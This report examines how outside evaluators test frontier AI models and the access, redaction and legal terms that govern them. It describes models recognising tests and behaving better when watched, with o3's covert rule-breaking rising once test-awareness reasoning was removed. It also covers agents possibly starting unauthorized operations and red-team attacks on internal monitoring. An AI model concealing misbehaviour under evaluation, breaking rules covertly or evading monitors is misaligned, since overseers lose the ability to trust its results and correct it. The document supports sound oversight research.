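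A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of an evaluator's tests, misbehaves at a rate *a* in those tests and at a rate *b* in the others. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in real use is *b*. With *r* at 80 percent, *a* at 1 percent and *b* at 10 percent, the evaluator measures 2.8 percent, less than a third of the real rate. More tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around 2.8 percent without moving the estimate towards 10 percent. A black-box evaluator also can't distinguish this model from one that never recognises tests and misbehaves 2.8 percent of the time everywhere.

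Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to measure how recognizing a test affected its behavior. When they removed passages about possibly being evaluated, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Editing the text might have affected the model in other ways, but the rates moved in opposite directions, as expected if test recognition was the cause. Customers can't normally make such edits, so the experiment needed OpenAI's cooperation.

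A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so reading its reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations and found unspoken signs of test recognition in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8 percent. In a later study, using a technique that translates activations into text, Anthropic found unspoken signs 16 percent of the time. These percentages are rough because the techniques can be wrong and nobody has ground truth for whether a model has recognised a test.

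Developers can also alter a model's internal activations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to run such tests themselves. It asks for at least four things:

- the model's full reasoning text, not a summary
- the ability to train the model further (fine-tuning)
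- versions of the model with weaker safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training has hidden
- activations, along with any tool the developer has built for suppressing test recognition

More generally, it argues that outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

Apollo Research does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in this proposal, but the o3 experiment supports the proposal's main point. The proposal goes too far in requiring evaluators to assume that a model's recognition that it is being tested affects every black-box result. If a model deceives a user in a test, the evaluator still learns that it can. Recognition mainly makes good results less reliable, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave worse outside it.

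### METR's exercise with four companies

Even a perfect test of the finished model can come too late, because developers use new models internally before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks could arise at this stage, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Apollo Research says that testing final versions could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

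Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning text, for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its research was progressing. Anthropic had separately let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring, and METR used those findings in the assessment.

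METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorized operation, but could not have made it very hard to stop. To reach this conclusion, METR needed to know what unreleased models could do and how well each company was monitoring them, which it could not have learned by testing released models. In a progress report that June, METR said the greater access had allowed it to set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

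The editorial terms were also better than before. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR allowed any company to leave the exercise without the public finding out, until the company approved information for the public report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company missing from that report never joined or withdrew after receiving a private report it disliked.

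The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had made it slower to contest redactions. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These admissions make the report more credible, but they also suggest that readers should not take a lack of criticism of a company as praise.

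### Research speed at Anthropic

METR next studied one company in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

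METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The index alone is not enough to establish whether progress had doubled, so readers would also need to see METR's other evidence.

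The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

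Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted report in November 2026. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December, but wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in private. New Jersey's appeals court took a similar view of TrueAllele's source code in *Pickett*.

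Access to private documents has also let METR check what Anthropic tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2.

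METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument using non-public material and, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can therefore still publish a clearly negative judgement.

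### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It argued that they could then publish conclusions about risks even where the company had to keep the underlying information secret.

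Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic compares them to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

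OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Between them, they are to examine the alignment of its models, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend, as well as its safeguards and monitoring. Each evaluator works on a subject agreed with OpenAI:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says they will look for attempts by models to undermine human control, during training, in evaluations and when OpenAI's staff use the models. They will also check whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.
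- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks. It will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR had already worked with OpenAI in this way. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.
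- Goodfire, the fourth evaluator, is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apart from METR's assessment of research speed, the main terms of the 2026 arrangements were as follows.

| | Four-company exercise, February–March | METR at Anthropic, announced October | OpenAI's four pilots, announced November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most capable internal models, full reasoning text and selected non-public information | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | A separate agreed scope for each evaluator |
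| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Delay | None, but companies saw a draft a week early | None reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto over publication | None over the joint report, but a company could withdraw silently | None | None, as evaluators publish independently |

METR's access at Anthropic looks the broadest, because an evaluator who can look around may find a problem that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. Anthropic's redaction rights, as written, are also narrower than those it had for the assessment of research speed. But Anthropic decides what information belongs in the categories, so the difference in practice depends on how strictly it interprets them.

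OpenAI's right to request a delay could be useful when an evaluator finds a way around the company's monitoring, because publishing it at once would help attackers. Computer security researchers often give a company time to fix such a fault before they publish it. A delay would be harder to justify for a finding that wouldn't help attackers, such as evidence that a model deceives users.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right matters because a report can mislead readers who don't know what the evaluator was unable to examine. Other conditions can also go undisclosed. The public report on Evolv's weapons scanner did not mention that the vendor had paid for the test and edited the drafts.

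### Criticism and the companies' reasons

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than these pilots provide. On 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, he said that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators the same level of access as its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and thought the four evaluators were well chosen, but agreed that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge.

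OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found this plausible. The pilots can satisfy the accord and still fall short of what Altman promised, because the accord requires less.

Critics have also complained for years that developers use outside evaluators too little. METR's list of its evaluations gives this some support. Of the 15 model evaluations METR had published by autumn 2026, 12 involved the developer, and all 12 covered OpenAI or Anthropic models. Some came well after release. METR published its GPT-4o evaluation, for example, almost three months after the launch. Developers also use other evaluators, so the list doesn't measure all outside testing. In 2024, Google gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, though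 only with black-box access.

The companies' main reason for limiting access is security. Anthropic says some information about its models could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. An evaluator that works with several competing developers is also an attractive target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

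Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving up access. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames in conversation. Embedded evaluators can work on the developer's premises and equipment, so sensitive data never has to leave the company. Security is therefore a better reason to control where evaluators work than to limit what they see.

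Outside testing also takes up a company's time and staff while it is trying to release a model. Anthropic has said that its early work with METR required considerable scientific and engineering support. A developer that finishes a model a week before launch can't offer a three-week test of the final version without postponing the release. But it can let evaluators start on earlier checkpoints and use the last week to check whether the results hold for the final version. This is easier if the evaluators already work inside the company.

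## Proposed access standards and legal powers to inspect

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have mostly negotiated separate terms with each outside evaluator. Researchers have proposed common standards to replace these private deals. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the legal power to demand access to a model.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator's access along three dimensions: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

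For the first dimension, they add a grey-box category between black-box and white-box access. In their scheme, black-box access can include the model's reasoning text and a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internals, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to pick each possible next token. White-box access adds full activations, as well as gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change its output.

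Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer 0.1 percent of the time. An evaluator who can only read answers has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it in 1,000 attempts, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.1 percent from a single query. This works less well for long answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the model could word them in countless ways.

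Information about the model can matter as much as access to it. An evaluator who knows the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can better judge whether the model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the developer had instructed it to refuse.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

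| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with reasoning text, checkpoints, helpful-only versions and a way to switch off safety filters | System prompt, topics covered by the training data, statements about internal tests, performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | Methods behind the internal tests, settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days |
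| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues designed the access levels to specify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign the code promise this access to outside evaluators, and it can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with much greater abilities, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation results. They also argue that companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks.

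This reading of the code is plausible but partly inferred. For example, the code requires developers to give evaluators monitoring a released model access to its least restricted version and its reasoning text. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the cost and security risk are similar. They acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently.

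The time requirement is clearer, because the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had less time than that with GPT-5 (three weeks), and the UK AI Security Institute had much less with Claude Opus 4.6 (three working days). Developers that sign the code will therefore have to change their release schedules or explain why a shorter test was enough.

A single level can also mislead, because an evaluator inside a company may have AL3 access to documents but only black-box access to the model. Evaluators would do better to report the three dimensions separately.

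### What an auditor can conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels set out what an auditor would need to see to support increasingly strong claims about a company.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
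| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks, with black-box access to several versions and some internal information | Testers found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only expert testing brings out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
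| AAL-3 (high) | Years, with white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion, chips that someone tampered with before delivery |

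The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's statements about its practices. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts them, while at AAL-2 the auditor looks for direct evidence and also checks that the system under test is the one customers get. An audit at either level is unlikely to expose a company that tries to deceive its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound test of one system can give a false picture of the rest. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use an internal model with far broader permissions. A developer may also loosen a safety filter a week after the audit. Audit reports should therefore state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw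 an unfavourable inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. In METR's exercise with four companies, by contrast, a company could withdraw without the public finding out.

They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several co-authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could carry out such audits. But the paper also acknowledges how little the cheaper audits can establish.

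In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. METR's eleven-week study of research speed at Anthropic had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, including interviews and internal data, but it was much narrower than an AAL-2 audit because it did not examine whether the company's safeguards worked.

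### Checking the developer's work or testing independently

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' view of what outside assessment is for, and distinguishes between confirming a developer's own evaluation and testing the model by other methods.

An assessor who confirms a developer's work might rerun some of its tests, especially if the model scored just below a danger threshold. They might also ask whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only familiarity with microbiology. In a broader review, they would follow the developer's reasoning from its test results to its decision that the model is safe to release. The forum warns that documents show how the developer designed its safeguards, but the safeguards may work differently in practice.

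The assessor chooses the methods in what the forum calls a robustness assessment. METR uses its own sets of tasks, and other testers try to bypass a model's safeguards as an attacker would. The forum calls a third function supplementation, in which outside specialists design tests that the developer lacks the expertise or staff to run. This is closer to consultancy than to independent evaluation because the tests are for the developer's internal use.

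A developer that pays only to have its results confirmed may never learn about problems its own tests can't detect. Edgeworth confirmed ShotSpotter's arithmetic, but the figures relied on customer complaints, which could not reveal false alerts that nobody had reported. Independent tests can reveal such problems, but they can't show whether a developer left unfavourable results out of its own report. A thorough evaluation therefore needs both independent tests and a check of the developer's own testing.

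The forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights. It also describes developers as choosing when to involve outsiders and how deeply. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors define the measures and widen the scope when they find a problem. Their approach is better for finding unexpected faults. A developer that trusts its own tests may see no need for outsiders to look beyond them, where they would find what it had overlooked.

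### Security and trade secrets

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it could help someone steal a model, copy the methods behind it or misuse it. Charnock and colleagues take these risks seriously. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and criminals would value notes on how testers got past a safeguard. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers could also accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

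Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, partly through three workshops, and Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security problem. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table lists the high ratings next to what an evaluator could learn from each kind of access.

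| Access to | Problems rated high | What an evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Bypassing of safeguards | Basic evidence of what the model can do |
| System prompt and settings | None | Why the model refused or failed a task |
| Developer's test data and results | Accidental exposure | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims |
| Tools and connected systems | Access that outlasts the evaluation | How the model behaves as an agent |
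| Weights and activations, to read | Model theft, accidental exposure | Hidden abilities and signs that the model recognises a test |
| Weights and activations, to change | Tampering, bypassing of safeguards, use as a weapon, access that outlasts the evaluation | What the model could do with its safety training removed |
| Training data | Copying of the developer's methods, accidental exposure | What the model may have learned |
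| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the evaluation | Whether the company has undisclosed training runs |

Infrastructure and raw training data provide the least evidence relative to the risk of sharing them, at least in a test of one model's abilities. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from a data centre's layout about whether a model can help make a weapon, although an AAL-3 auditor looking for secret training runs would need records of computing use. A summary of how much dangerous material the training data contains would often be enough. The developer's settings and test records provide much more evidence relative to the risk, because an evaluator can use them to check the developer's claims and the developer can remove hazardous details before sharing them.

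The matrix puts activations and weights in the same row, which makes white-box access look riskier than it has to be. Anyone who stole the weights would have a working copy of the model. But an evaluator can study activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and researchers have used activations to find signs that Claude recognized a test without saying so.

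Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access. Much of that danger disappears if the evaluator works on an isolated copy, because changes to the copy can't affect customers. The copy could still be dangerous if it leaked. Even so, letting evaluators fine-tune the most capable models is probably worth the risk, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

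Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and few of their examples involve evaluators. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and its weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a strong argument against giving evaluators copies of a model, but a weaker one against letting them work on the developer's own machines. Black-box access to a released model also adds little risk, because any customer already has that access. The extra risk comes from access to versions that are unreleased or have weaker safeguards.

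For most of these problems, the recommended protections are ordinary security measures: hardware keys, login details that expire automatically, machines that block users from exporting data, staff vetting and contracts with penalties. New Jersey's appeals court reasoned similarly when it said a protective order could keep TrueAllele's source code from competitors. Such measures protect knowledge less well, because evaluators still remember a training method after their logins expire. Hurel and colleagues suggest restricting information to those who need it and adding non-compete terms on intellectual property.

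Hurel and colleagues want sessions to be logged and developers to review evaluators' queries for signs of theft. This protection conflicts with independence. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the developer from watching the tests, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. A neutral party could hold the logs and open them only if someone suspected a breach. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

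The vocabulary isn't settled either. Hurel and colleagues use the labels AL1 to AL3 but put system prompts and raw reasoning text in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore lead to a dispute unless it lists what the evaluator will get.

### Researchers without an invitation

These proposals mostly concern evaluators whom a developer has agreed to work with, not researchers who test a released model as customers and risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to punish good-faith safety research that follows rules for reporting flaws. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help vet researchers, so that a company would not decide alone who was acting in good faith.

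Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour terms and liability waivers among their recommended contract clauses. These would help invited evaluators but wouldn't protect anyone who hasn't signed the contract.

Governments have done little to protect independent researchers who test AI systems. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for bias or deception, which aren't security flaws in the usual sense. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on harmful outputs of generative AI from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. A company's promise not to close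 researchers' accounts would address that problem more directly than a change in copyright law.

### What the law compels

California and New York require disclosure rather than inspection. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report, for each new frontier model, how far they involved outside evaluators. It doesn't require outside testing before release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. They may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

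New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the act relies on published safety plans and on incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties don't yet apply. The US federal framework is voluntary, so it does not by itself give officials a right to inspect a model without the developer's consent.

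The European Union has gone much further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out either kind of evaluation.

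The Commission set out the details on 20 July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for model weights, source code and access to the computers that run the model, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. These powers go beyond AL3, which does not include the weights.

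A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

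The European Commission does not have to inspect every model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a general-purpose model can prompt action by filing a complaint.

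When the Commission appoints an expert, the developer can object but can't choose a replacement. Factories in Gujarat similarly lost the power to pick their auditors when audits there were reformed. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could make it harder to appoint METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, whose experience comes partly from working with the developers.

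The public may not learn much from a compulsory inspection. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Commission generally can't disclose business secrets it obtains, though it can do so over a company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. The public could therefore learn less from an EU inspection than from METR's work at Anthropic, even if the EU inspector saw far more than METR did.
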